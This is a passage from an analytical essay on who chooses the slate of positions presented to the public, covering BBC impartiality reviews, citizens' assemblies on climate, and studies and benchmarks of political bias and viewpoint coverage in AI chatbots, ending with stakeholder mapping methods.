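The Trust then asked Stuart Prebble, an experienced programme maker, to find out how far the BBC had put Bridcut's principles into practice. Researchers at Cardiff University compared coverage from 2007 and 2012 of immigration, religion in the UK and the country's relationship with the EU. They found a slightly wider range of opinion in 2012 but no clear statistical evidence that the BBC had changed its approach. The comparison is rough because the two years had different news stories. The Trust also thought that many programme makers had been following the principles before Bridcut wrote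 them down.

Cardiff's more striking result was that politicians became more dominant in coverage of immigration and the EU between 2007 and 2012, although their share of voices fell sharply in stories about religion. Prebble thought this reliance on politicians had probably made the BBC miss public concern about immigration in earlier years, when the main parties were reluctant to raise the subject. Even in 2013, he expected most interviews to deal more with how to handle the effects of immigration policy than with whether immigration should be lower in general. This fits Bennett's account of news that follows official debate, and it shows that a broadcaster can adopt a wider model of balance and still take its positions from politicians.

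However, a position can be represented without its usual spokesperson. The Cardiff researchers counted fewer interviews in 2012 than in 2007 with UKIP, the party that campaigned to leave the EU. Yet politicians from other parties amply represented Eurosceptic views like UKIP's, which a count of party appearances alone would have missed.

Under the wheel model, editors still have to make most of the decisions that the seesaw model seemed to make for them. They must decide how many positions to include, which strands of thought are significant and how long a neglected one can wait for its turn. The Cardiff researchers, who built wheels of opinion for the three topics, also had to choose the categories before they could count anything. The word "knowingly" matters too, because an editor who has never heard of a position can't knowingly leave it out.

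Viewers can complain, but the commitment is hard to enforce from outside. Showing that one programme omitted a position doesn't prove a breach, since another programme might have covered it, and few people can monitor everything the BBC broadcasts. The BBC Trust could commission such monitoring. It told the BBC to find ways of covering opinion that hadn't emerged through Parliament, and it welcomed plans to appoint "story champions" for long-running subjects and to give editors more time to check that they had included all the relevant opinions. In 2017 the communications regulator Ofcom took over outside regulation of the BBC from the Trust.

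### How Climate Assembly UK got its options

Citizens' assemblies divide the choice of positions among more people than referendums or broadcasting do. Climate Assembly UK is a useful example because two teams of researchers studied it closely. It brought together 108 randomly selected people for six weekends between January and May 2020. Elstub, Carrick and colleagues (2021), in *The Scope of Climate Assemblies*, surveyed 99 of the members and 21 of the expert witnesses, and interviewed 28 members and 16 MPs, officials and others connected with the assembly. The second team, CAST, observed the evidence sessions but not the voting, and interviewed an organiser, one of the leading experts and a parliamentary spokesperson.

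The first choice was the remit, which six committees of the House of Commons set when they commissioned the assembly. They asked how the UK should meet its target of net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Parliament had just put that target into law, and the spokesperson told CAST that this allowed the committees to ask how to reach net zero instead of whether to. The question also fixed the date at 2050, although the members were divided. In surveys, 45% thought the date was about right and 37% thought it was too late.

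The committees also listed the topics they wanted the assembly to cover. Elstub and colleagues report that travel, the home, and what people buy and eat had priority, while freight transport, green investment, direct industrial emissions and emissions from imported goods could be dropped if time ran short. Some members later asked why nobody had told them about freight. When such gaps came up, the facilitators often blamed a lack of time. Time was short, but the committees had decided beforehand which topics to drop in that case.

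Involve, the charity that also ran the Cambridge assembly, organised the process. With Parliament's approval, it chose a team of expert leads to oversee the content. An academic panel of 12 helped the leads, as did an advisory panel of 19 people from companies, public bodies and charities, all with some connection to climate change. The organisers tried to balance the advisory panel by demographics, political background and type of stakeholder. Specialists in Parliament's science office proposed the members of both panels and settled the membership with the expert leads, whose work the panels would check.

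The expert leads then drafted the programme, including which witnesses to invite and what each should cover, and sent it to the advisory panel for comment. The panel could object to a speaker or point out a missing one, but assembly members had no part in this. One witness told Elstub and colleagues that members should have been able to request more speakers.

According to CAST, members considered 139 policy options across all the topics and voted on them at the end. Experts had written 100 in advance, and members wrote the other 39 late in the process. More than 80% of the experts' options won majority support, as did all 39 of the members' own. The options may have been good, but members could agree to as many as they liked, and people tend to agree with survey statements, so some different options might have passed just as easily. Rebecca Willis, one of the expert leads, later said there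 had been "a little bit too much" choosing from prepared options, and that with so much agreement the only way to find the less popular ones was to look for slightly lower scores.

Members of the group that dealt with travel could choose from a preset list of three ways to influence demand for flights, all of them taxes. The most popular had the support of 29 of the 36 people who voted. CAST concludes that the assembly recommended a tax on flights because it had nothing else to recommend. That goes a little too far, since members could have opposed all three, but the vote is much better evidence of which tax they preferred than of whether they preferred a tax to, say, a limit on airport expansion.

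The same 36 people ranked five futures for flying. Passenger numbers would fall by 15% in one and rise by between 20% and 65% in the other four. The two leading futures had increases of 50% and 25%, so the assembly formally recommended growth of 25–50% by 2050. The 25% future had eight first-choice votes, and the one with a 15% fall had seven. If one person had switched from the 25% rise to the 15% fall, the assembly might have recommended something quite different.

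Members themselves had asked for one of the five futures, "fly less until technology improves", which had a 20% increase. It may have taken votes from a similar future, either flying less, which its name suggests, or the 25% future, which is closer to it in numbers. Since members ranked the futures, a recount without it would show which one lost votes to it.

Preset material also affected the reasons that members gave. Speakers' slides listed pros and cons for each policy, and CAST found that the final report repeated some of the phrases, such as "additional employment opportunities", word for word as members' views. People can sincerely agree with points they are shown, but the method makes it hard to tell what they would have thought of alone. Policy experts are also unlikely to list everyday objections, like having no time to take a broken toaster to a repair café.

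The case for preset options is practical. Sarah Allan, who led the work for Involve, told CAST that a very open process might have produced recommendations that did not add up to net zero by 2050, which would have been politically difficult and not very useful. Willis wanted members to develop more of the recommendations themselves, but admitted this was hard to organise with the time and money available.

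### What a broad remit does to the slate

Organisers have to divide the work when a remit is as wide as net zero. The assembly split its members at random into three topic groups for most of the second weekend and all of the third. On some recommendations, only members of the relevant group voted, so in effect a third of the assembly decided on flying. One member complained to Elstub and colleagues that the public would read the recommendations on homes and farming as his, although he had heard none of the evidence behind them.

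Elstub and colleagues asked assembly members how much they had influenced decisions, on a scale from 1 (most) to 5 (least). The average rose from 2.12 after the first weekend to 3.01 after the third, when members had been working in groups, and was 2.90 over the later online weekends. The split into groups may not be the main reason members felt less influential, because their task had also changed. They wrote their own general principles on the first weekend but voted on options prepared by experts on the third. A second assembly with groups but no preset options would help to separate the effects of the two changes.

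To deal with this, Elstub and colleagues propose setting the agenda in two steps. An authority would choose a broad topic, so that the advice is useful to it, and members would then pick the specific questions after some initial learning. Members who cared about freight could have put it back on the list. The proposal is sensible, but it would give early briefings more influence, because members would choose their questions from what they had just heard.

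### Irish and Dutch members who could add options

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly gave its 99 members more freedom when it took up climate change in 2017, but their recommendations still followed the witnesses. The government asked how the state could make Ireland a leader in tackling climate change, without specifying a target or a date. Fifteen witnesses (nine researchers and six advocates) spoke over two weekends and put forward about 60 policy options. Members could propose others, but all 13 recommendations reflected a witness's suggestion, and each passed with at least 80% of the vote.

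Twelve interviews with people involved help explain this. A member recalled asking the experts to tell the assembly what to recommend, because "we are complete novices to this". One of the six experts on the advisory group said the group had raised most of the recommendations that went to a vote, though its official job was only to help design the programme and check whether ideas were feasible. Options were more likely to reach the ballot if a witness argued for them strongly or several witnesses mentioned them.

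The experts largely set the limits of the debate, but the members still made real choices within them. They turned about 60 options into 13 recommendations, and the prime minister immediately rejected one of these, a tax on greenhouse gas emissions from farming.

In a Dutch online consultation on climate policy, researchers and policymakers chose the ten policies that participants could assess. The 10,810 participants used sliders to show how much more effort they wanted the government to put into each policy, while the screen showed whether their choices would cut emissions by 55% by 2030. When the researchers read 2,000 of the participants' comments, the most common complaint, with 148 mentions, was that the list of policies was too short. Participants could also suggest their own ideas, and some proposed giving legal rights to nature. The final report printed a sample of these ideas but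 left them out of its main conclusions because the researchers could not decide on criteria for including them.

But participants also explained their choices in writing, and the researchers drew four principles from these explanations. One was that people would not accept measures that affected them personally unless they could see the government acting against large polluters. Dutch policymakers had not been fully aware of these principles. So people choosing from a closed list of policies can still contribute new reasons if they can explain their choices in writing. This evidence is weakened by the fact that two of the researchers who compared the Dutch exercise with the Irish assembly had helped to develop the Dutch exercise.

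France's climate convention went further than either and asked its 150 members to write the measures themselves, which produced 149 proposals. But CAST attributes their proposal for a law against ecocide partly to the legal experts the organisers provided to help them draft laws.

### Ways to challenge a slate

The usual safeguard is an advisory group whose members hold opposing views. It works best before the assembly meets, when adding a speaker or an option is still easy. But like Fishkin's advisory board, it can miss anything that none of its members would raise. Climate Assembly UK had such a group, yet Willis told CAST that the organisers and speakers were reluctant to talk about where money and power lie in climate policy.

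Publishing the list of speakers lets outsiders object as well, if it appears early enough for the organisers to act. The Irish assembly also invited proposals from the public on climate change, received 1,205 and put 1,185 of them online. Anyone can compare those submissions with the ballot and ask why a popular proposal isn't there, a check that few organisers make so easy.

Members of citizens' assemblies can ask for witnesses of their own. In Ireland they could suggest speakers, and the organisers invited some of them. A steering group of members also commented on the plans for each meeting. Irish members voted to move climate change from last of five topics to third, and to give it two weekends instead of one.

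Members challenge the choice of positions most directly when they change the ballot. Climate Assembly UK allowed its members to do this to a small extent. Besides adding a future for flying and 39 options of their own, they had one of the flight taxes reworded so that it would rise with distance as well as with the number of flights. In Ireland, members commented on successive drafts of the climate ballot, although the advisory group seems to have written most of it.

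The order of votes can matter as much as the wording. In April 2017, the Irish assembly voted on abortion in stages. First, 87% of members voted that the constitutional article protecting the unborn should not be kept in full. Next, they chose between deleting the article and amending or replacing it, and 56% preferred to amend or replace it. Later ballots covered what should replace it and what the law should allow. Voting in stages let members decide on the constitution and on abortion law separately, but the 44% who wanted deletion lost that option before anyone knew what the replacement would be.

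### Whether an advisory group only moves the choice back a step

A sceptic could object, with some truth, that none of this settles who chooses the sides, because whoever appoints the advisory group chooses them indirectly. At Climate Assembly UK, for example, parliamentary committees commissioned the assembly, parliamentary staff nominated its panels, and the expert leads helped to agree the panels' membership. Adding another body to appoint the panels would only raise the question of who appoints that body.

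However, people usually have less power over the result the further removed they are from writing the ballot. Whoever writes it can often tell which option a given list will help. Someone who nominates a panel member months earlier is much less able to predict the ballot, unless she picks people whose answers she already knows. So a balanced panel offers some protection even when a single official appoints it, while a panel of like-minded people offers very little.

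People also need to know who chose a list before they can take a complaint about it to the right person. The committees recorded which topics were secondary, so Elstub and colleagues could trace the missing session on freight to them. A member who was unhappy about the omission could raise it with her MP instead of arguing with a facilitator who had no say in it.

But a name is of little use if the objection comes too late. The members of Climate Assembly UK wrote their own 39 options in the final stage, after most of the votes on the experts' options. Organisers could instead publish a draft list of positions while members are still hearing evidence, along with the suggestions they rejected and why. A critic would then only need to argue that the list should include one more position, which is much easier than arguing that the wrong people appointed the panel.

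## Who chooses the positions when an AI system advises

A resident who thinks a citizens' assembly left out a position can look up who set the remit and who sat on the advisory panel. If she asks a chatbot what the city should do about traffic and the answer leaves out her position, she has no similar record to check. The chatbot composes its list of positions as it writes. The people who wrote its training text, the company that developed it, the organisation that deploys it, the websites it searches and the resident herself have all influenced that list.

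### Where the list comes from

A language model first learns from a very large amount of text. Positions that many people write about presumably come up more readily in its answers than positions people mostly talk about. "Buses first" could easily be left out, because no party proposes it and newspapers may hardly cover it. The developer then trains the model further, often on people's ratings of its answers. Fisher and colleagues argue that both kinds of data can bias a model, often without anybody intending it. They add that even a model that is neutral on average could give biased answers in particular cases, because its output varies by chance. A resident who asks the same question twice might therefore get three positions the first time and four the second.

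Written instructions also affect which positions a chatbot presents. A developer usually gives its chatbot a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. Operators, the organisations that build their own services on a model, can write their own. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the standards of even-handedness that the company wants Claude to meet on its own platforms, but notes that outside developers don't have to follow them and can set Claude up to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. A city could deploy a chatbot that discusses only the three policies in its consultation document, and residents couldn't know this unless the city published the instructions.

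If the system searches the web, the pages it finds can add positions or displace others. The wording of the question also matters. During the 2024 American election campaign, MIT researchers put 12,000 election-related questions to a dozen leading models almost daily and found the models "sensitive to steering" (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*).

Someone with full access to a system could find out where an omission came from by changing one thing at a time. If "buses first" appears when the city removes its instructions, those instructions were keeping it out. If it appears only when the chatbot can search the web, the model probably didn't learn enough about it in training. A resident can change only her own question, and she has to think of the missing position before she can ask about it.

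### What the developers' rules ask for

Developers publish rules about contested questions, and these rules differ on which views to include. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, models should describe significant views fairly, particularly views that reliable sources support. This standard is close to Wikipedia's policy on due weight and would probably include the same traffic positions.

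Anthropic wants Claude to try to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets similar defaults that operators can adjust. This approach is closer to Michael Hand's criterion for teachers, although consensus and good reasons do not always coincide. It also does not specify how many perspectives to include.

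Anthropic also wants Claude to give the best case for most viewpoints if a user asks, in terms their supporters would recognise. This helps a resident only if she has already heard of tradable permits, because otherwise she won't know to ask about them.

Some of the character traits on which Anthropic has trained its models since early 2024 also assume that positions range from conservative to progressive. One is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal, and another is to respect traditional values alongside more progressive viewpoints. These aims are sensible for many American disputes, but they do little to help the model notice that an answer about traffic has left out the position that each district should decide for itself.

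When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the company said it wanted the model to understand and articulate "both sides" of a contentious issue. Read literally, this fixes the number of sides at two but doesn't specify which two. That suits a yes-or-no referendum, but for an open question about traffic, a person or system still has to reduce the positions to a pair, which carries the risks of bundling that Ostrogorski's paradox illustrates.

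In all three cases, the company writes a general criterion and the model applies it to each question. The companies have little alternative, since nobody can list the positions for every question users might ask. But the model then determines which views on a city's traffic are significant, or whether a consensus exists, when the developer's employees may never have thought about that city. A BBC editor also applies a vague standard, but she can explain to colleagues who ask why she left something out.

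### The American government's rule

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user prompted those judgements or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling agencies to put the two principles into contracts and obtain documentation from vendors.

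The order covers only government purchases, though it may also affect what a chatbot tells a voter at home if developers find it easier to sell everyone the same model. It is also weak protection against missing positions. A company might break the rule if it told its model never to mention permits because the company disliked them. If the model left permits out because the training text rarely mentioned them, users would see the same list, but the company would have encoded nothing intentionally.

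In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Stanford political economist Andrew Hall writes that the administration's effort to make AI "free from ideological bias" did not yet come with guidance on how to define or measure such bias, or how to avoid sliding into censorship. Until better tools exist, he thinks, technology executives are effectively left to decide the ideological direction of their models. Documentation can show outsiders what criterion a developer chose, but they still need a way to test whether the model's answers meet it.

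### Anthropic's paired-prompt test

Anthropic released one such test in November 2025, an automated version of a method it had used on its models since February of that year. The testers write two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, for example one about Democratic and one about Republican healthcare policy. They give each request to the model separately, and a second model, the grader, compares the two answers. The set has 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence.

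The grader measures three things. The first is even-handedness, which means that both answers engage with the request in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The second is whether answers acknowledge opposing perspectives, and the third is how often the model refuses to help. The results weight all pairs equally, regardless of how much the public cares about each topic.

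Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic regards the top four as similar. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives in 46% of its answers, compared with 31% to 35% for Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Llama 4. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to later ones.

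Anthropic tested its own product and used that product as the grader, so some suspicion is reasonable, though it is some reassurance that two rivals scored slightly higher. A bigger concern is that the Claude models ran with a system prompt that included instructions on even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic found that these prompts can appreciably affect the results, so part of the gap between Claude and GPT-5 may come from the instructions.

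The choice of grader seems to matter less, except for Llama 4. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual even-handedness judgements, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a check on 250 prompts, in which the two models differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and people disagreed about it. Sonnet 4.5 failed such pairs, so Llama 4's score of 66% depends partly on how strictly the grader treats answers like that.

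A more basic limit applies even with perfect graders. Write *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* for the two requests in pair *i*, *M*(*pᵢ*) and *M*(*qᵢ*) for the model's answers, and *g* for the grader's rating of the pair. With *n* pairs, the score is

*score* = (1/*n*) × Σ *g*(*M*(*pᵢ*), *M*(*qᵢ*))

Suppose a pair of prompts asks for one essay in favour of closing the city centre to cars and another in favour of keeping it open. Two models write equally good essays on both sides and get full marks. When asked an open question about what the city should do, the first model lists keeping access, charging drivers, closing the centre, and improving buses first. The second lists only keeping access and closing the centre. Both models still have the same score, because the test didn't ask for a list of options and the grader never compared anything with the case for buses.

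The measure of opposing perspectives doesn't fill this gap, because an essay arguing for closure can earn credit by conceding that some people want to keep driving, which is already the other position in the pair.

Testers could add more pairs, so that a model that argued badly for "buses first" would lose marks. With *k* positions there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, which is six for the four traffic positions and 66 for the twelve versions of the charge. But the testers would need the list of positions before they could write the pairs, and the test would still not show whether the model mentions buses to someone who hasn't asked about them. Benchmarks such as OvertonBench and PARETO address coverage more directly. Anthropic acknowledges that very different measures of political bias are possible and might give quite different results.

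### What a left-right rating can detect

Hall and two other political scientists, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, asked the public, rather than a model, to judge political slant. They gave questions on 30 political topics to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to 10,007 Americans without naming the models. The respondents compared answers head to head, making 180,126 assessments in all. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), respondents, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as significantly left-leaning.

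Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that for 18 of the 30 questions, users thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Respondents rated Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). When the researchers prompted models to take a neutral stance, the answers expressed more ambivalence and users saw them as more neutral. Republicans then became modestly more interested in using the models.

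Ratings like these can reveal loaded words, a scornful tone or a much weaker case for one party's view. They are especially persuasive when people on the favoured side see the slant too. Accurate answers can also seem slanted, since a resident who believes the trial increased traffic might call a correct report of the counters biased. But according to the abstract, the study's topics tended to involve trade-offs between values, which measurements like traffic counts could not settle, so mistaking accuracy for bias probably explains little of the result.

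An answer that fairly presents keeping access, a charge and closure could seem neutral to everyone and still leave out the 60 residents of Canal Street, whose demand for a cap on traffic in their street is neither party's position. Respondents can notice the omission only if they already know the position. Comparing two answers reveals the omission only if one of them includes the position, and if every model has learned from similar text, perhaps none will.

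A left-right rating also doesn't show whether an answer became more neutral by adding positions or by softening its language. A chatbot that changed "the city should charge drivers" to "some people favour a charge, but others disagree" might well seem less slanted without describing any other policy. Researchers could separate the two effects by counting the positions in the answers before and after the neutral prompt.

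### The Dutch test of chatbots as voting advisers

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared the voting advice of four chatbots with that of two established online voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. It described the comparison in *AP warns* (2025), a press release issued shortly before the general election of 29 October. Firstpost names the chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat. According to Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025), the authority created 1,500 fictitious voter profiles and asked the chatbots for the three parties that best matched each one.

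The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases. One chatbot did so more than 80% of the time. Fifteen parties sat in parliament, so if each had come first equally often, these two would have accounted for about 13% of the answers. That figure may not be the right target, because it assumes that the profiles fitted all the parties equally. The authority's stronger evidence is that some parties, including the Christian democratic CDA and the farmers' party BBB, almost never came first, even when a profile exactly matched their views.

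The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says the problem arises because chatbots were not designed as voting aids and rely on unverifiable training data and on internet information that may be wrong or out of date. This explains why a chatbot would make mistakes, but not why the mistakes favoured these two parties. One possible reason is that the training data contained more text about them, since they had won the most seats in the 2023 election. However, the centre-right VVD had won only one seat fewer than GroenLinks-PvdA, and the chatbots ranked it first much less often.

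Another possibility is that the chatbots reduced each profile to left or right and then named the most recognisable party at that end. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the PVV absorbed preferences for parties on the right, with 30% of the answers, and GroenLinks-PvdA absorbed those for parties on the left, with 25%. Researchers could test this explanation by giving a chatbot profiles that mix left-wing views on taxes with right-wing views on immigration. An even spread of recommendations would count against it.

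Recommending a party is different from listing positions. The chatbots in this test chose from a known set of parties, and the 56% covers only their first choices. A chatbot could describe all 15 parties accurately and still recommend the same two to nearly everyone. It could also recommend all 15 evenly and never mention a traffic policy that no party supports. Asking for three matches is closer to asking for a slate of positions, because a voter who saw only those three would miss the other 12.

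The pattern appears in more than one country. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that popular chatbots also tended to favour certain Danish parties, and Atkinson and Saproza found two German parties that Gemini hardly ever recommended. It is unclear how many votes this affects. University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) describes a Dutch survey in which 17.2% of respondents aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for election advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and older.

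The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, wants developers to stop people using chatbots for voting advice, and says systems that do give such advice should start to meet the EU's requirements for high-risk AI. Its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) again lists chatbots among the risks to election information. In a 2026 answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, a minister wrote that the government was examining whether it should have a role in keeping AI voting aids reliable, understandable and transparent. Even if chatbots were banned from recommending parties, a voter could still ask one about traffic and compare parties against the policies it happened to list.

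### What models will argue for

A model can't mention a position if its developer has trained it to avoid the subject. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, tried to map this limit for 27 models. They started with the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement quiz that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from authoritarian to libertarian. They asked each model to write a short essay on every statement, first without a role and then in eight extreme roles, such as an economically left-wing authoritarian. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated how far each essay agreed with the statement, and its ratings matched human judgements of agreement or disagreement for about 90% of 248 sampled essays.

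The researchers call the range of views a model will express in these roles its Overton window, regardless of what the public finds acceptable. DeepSeek-R1's window covered 1.3% of the possible space and Gemini 2.0 Flash's covered 67.5%, while most models covered less than half. Among Meta's models, coverage rose from 1.7% for Llama 2 to 50.6% for Llama 4. Few models would argue for strongly authoritarian positions or for positions that were both economically right-wing and socially liberal.

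The range of positions a model will argue for, its window, is separate from its default position. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the widest window, but its default without a role was clearly left-wing and liberal, at −5.1 on both axes. GPT-4's default was almost exactly in the centre, but its window was narrower, at 45.1%. A test that reported only the default would rank GPT-4 as more neutral, even though Gemini's window covered a wider range of positions.

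A model with a wide window can still leave positions out of its advice. These models took extreme positions because the researchers told them to, and a resident who asks an ordinary question about traffic gives no such instruction. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi also acknowledge that the area doesn't measure the quality of the arguments or show which statements a model refused to support. And two axes, one economic and one social, can't represent every dispute. It isn't obvious where "buses first" would go on them, or whether it would be far enough from "charge drivers" to count as a different position.

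### Whether models can count viewpoints

A chatbot that lists positions also has to recognise when two descriptions express the same one. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 762 arguments for and against claims on 100 topics from the debate website Kialo. GPT-4o rewrote each argument five ways in the style of related Reddit comments. The researchers then joined several versions into one paragraph and asked models how many distinct opinions it contained. In one example, eight passages expressed only four opinions, and four of the passages said that schools enforce conformity in ways that harm pupils' mental health.

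The best of 12 models gave the exact number in 36.2% of 500 cases, compared with 44.0% for people. The typical errors were small, however, and two of the models missed by slightly less than people on average (0.94 and 0.97 opinions, compared with 1.01). So the task is hard for both people and models, and the models' disadvantage is less clear when the size of the errors is considered.

The models' wrong answers tended to be too high. On the 47 paragraphs that every model got wrong, 71.5% of the answers were too high, 24.6% were too low, and the rest were invalid. Nie and colleagues conclude that models often mistake a difference in wording for a difference in opinion. That breakdown covers only the hardest cases, and it concerns arguments, whereas a slate contains answers to the question. "Closure would clean the air" and "closure would make streets safer" are two arguments for one position.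 The newest commercial models tested were also versions of GPT-4o, which better systems have since replaced.

If a model made the same mistake with policies, it might list "close the centre to cars", "pedestrianise the centre" and "ban private vehicles from the centre" as three positions. The list would seem to offer a wide choice, but the clones could split a vote or take space that "buses first" should have had. A second task in the study suggests a related weakness, because models were better at telling which side of a debate a passage supported than at identifying the particular opinion behind it. Qwen3-8B, for example, picked the correct side 92.4% of the time and the correct opinion 83.6% of the time. This kind of error matters less in a two-sided briefing than in a list of six positions.

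### Whether neutrality can be approximated

Fisher and colleagues argue that no developer can be completely neutral, because the ideal of neutrality itself favours values such as tolerance, nobody can fully predict an answer's consequences or know the intentions behind it, and biased data makes neutrality technically impossible. They recommend aiming for approximations instead, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They propose eight techniques that might bring a developer closer to neutrality, and these affect the slate of positions in quite different ways.

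A model can avoid presenting a list of positions by refusing a political question or by giving only related facts. Neither approach is free of bias. If the model refuses to discuss closure but will discuss a charge, it has shortened the list. Even stating the share of a budget that currently goes to schools can look like an endorsement of that share.

Under "reasonable pluralism", a model presents every reasonable viewpoint, so its answer depends on which viewpoints count as reasonable. Fisher and colleagues define such an answer as a set of viewpoints, but their definition leaves open who decides how many to include and which are reasonable. They tested models partly by labelling whether answers took this form, and GPT-4o's did for 99.3% of political opinion questions. But the label describes the type of answer, so presumably a response could receive it with two viewpoints or ten. GPT-4o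 also did the labelling, and its labels matched human judgements only 75% of the time in a small check.

Labelling the bias in an answer helps readers interpret the positions it lists, but a label probably can't show them a position that neither the model nor the labeller thought of. A developer could do better by publishing the whole system's instructions and test results. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that breaks down a model's leanings by dimension, such as economic views or attitudes to the establishment. It could usefully include sample questions with the positions the model listed for each, so that people on Canal Street could check whether any were missing.

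Two other techniques are uniform neutrality, in which a model gives everyone the same answer, and reflective neutrality, in which it mirrors each user's views. Under uniform neutrality, the shopkeeper and the parent would see the same traffic policies, which makes omissions easier to spot but means that each one affects everybody. Reflective neutrality may feel fair to the user, but it makes her less likely to come across a position she has never considered.

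The last technique relies on many different models, so people can make up for one system's omissions by consulting another. Suppose each of three chatbots has a 50% chance of leaving out "buses first". If their omissions are independent, the chance that all three leave it out is 0.5³, or 12.5%, but if all three learned from the same newspapers, that chance could be close to 50%. Fisher and colleagues think the market isn't yet diverse enough, and most people will probably ask only one chatbot anyway.

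The idea of approximate neutrality works best when there is a reference set of positions to compare against. If a survey finds six common positions on traffic and a chatbot lists three of them, adding a fourth raises its coverage from half to two thirds. Without a reference set, "more neutral" has no single meaning for a list of positions, because different tests for including a position give different results. A developer who accepts that perfect neutrality is impossible still has to decide and state whose positions the system should cover, then find out what those positions are.

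## Finding positions by mapping stakeholders and viewpoints

An adviser can find positions on an issue through stakeholder mapping, which means listing the people and groups who affect a decision or are affected by it, then working out what they want. *Who's in and why?* (Reed, Graves and colleagues, 2009) traces the method partly to companies, which mainly used it to mobilise, neutralise or defeat groups that could affect their plans. Development workers and environmental planners later used it to give marginal groups more influence.

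### From a decision to a list of positions

The adviser first has to define the decision. Suppose she defines it as "whether and how to restrict cars inside the ring road over the next five years". If Canal Street is just outside the ring road, its residents don't obviously belong on her map, although they would get the diverted traffic.

She then lists everyone who could influence the decision or be affected by it. To find them, she can use census data, accounts of earlier disputes and checklists of typical groups, and advertise for people to come forward. Her first list might contain shop owners, commuters, cyclists, the bus company and people who live in the centre.

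Next she interviews a few people from each group and asks whom else she should talk to, a method called snowball sampling. A shop owner sends her to a delivery driver, who says he would have to unload on Canal Street, so she goes there too. People mostly name people they know, so if nobody she meets knows the cleaners who drive in at 4 a.m., before the first bus, she may never hear about them. Starting with several people who don't know each other helps. She can also look for people who are poor, isolated or uninterested, a practice the management scholars Stuart Hart and Sanjay Sharma call "radical transactiveness".

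She then sorts the groups, perhaps by how much they stand to lose, to decide how to involve each one. Finally, she asks people in each group what the city should do, what else they could accept and why, and merges the answers that propose the same policy.

Reed and colleagues divide the methods for mapping stakeholders into three types by purpose. The table gives the main methods and some of the weaknesses they list.

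| Purpose | Methods | Weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify stakeholders | Focus groups, interviews, snowball sampling | A snowball sample depends on whom the first person knows |
| Sort stakeholders | Grids of interest and influence, card sorting by the stakeholders themselves, Q methodology | A grid can push some groups aside, and people sorting cards may not agree on the categories |
| Study their relationships | Tables of conflict and cooperation, social network analysis, knowledge mapping | Network analysis takes time and needs a specialist |

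The relationships between stakeholders matter to an adviser because several groups may be repeating one campaign. If shop owners, taxi firms and the car park's owner all get their information from the same business association, their similar statements are weaker evidence of wide agreement than they seem. But most of these methods map people, so the adviser still has to work out the positions herself.

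### Who drops out when power counts

In 1997 the management scholars Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed a model of stakeholder salience, meaning how much priority managers give to a group's claims. Salience depends on how many of three attributes managers think the group has. A group has power if it can get an organisation to do something it otherwise wouldn't, legitimacy if people generally regard its claim as proper, and urgency if the claim is very important to the group and can't wait.

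Three yes-or-no attributes give eight combinations. Mitchell, Agle and Wood named seven of them and treated anyone with no attributes as not a stakeholder. Four of the types appear in this example:

| Group | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shop owners | Yes | Yes | Yes | Definitive |
| Commuters | Yes | Yes | No | Dominant |
| Disabled residents | No | Yes | Yes | Dependent |
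| Future residents | No | Yes | No | Discretionary |

The table assumes that shop owners have an association that regularly meets councillors, and that they fear losing this year's Christmas trade. Commuters work for large employers who could move jobs elsewhere, but the commuters have time to adjust before any restrictions start. Disabled residents who need a car to reach a clinic in the centre have no organisation behind them. Future residents will live in flats that the city hasn't built yet. Someone else could fill in the table differently. For example, disabled residents would have power if they could take the council to court under equality law.

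If the adviser includes only groups with at least two attributes, she excludes future residents. If she requires power, she excludes disabled residents too, which leaves only shop owners and commuters. Her list may then have no position that combines closure with an exemption for disabled drivers, unless a shop owner suggests it.

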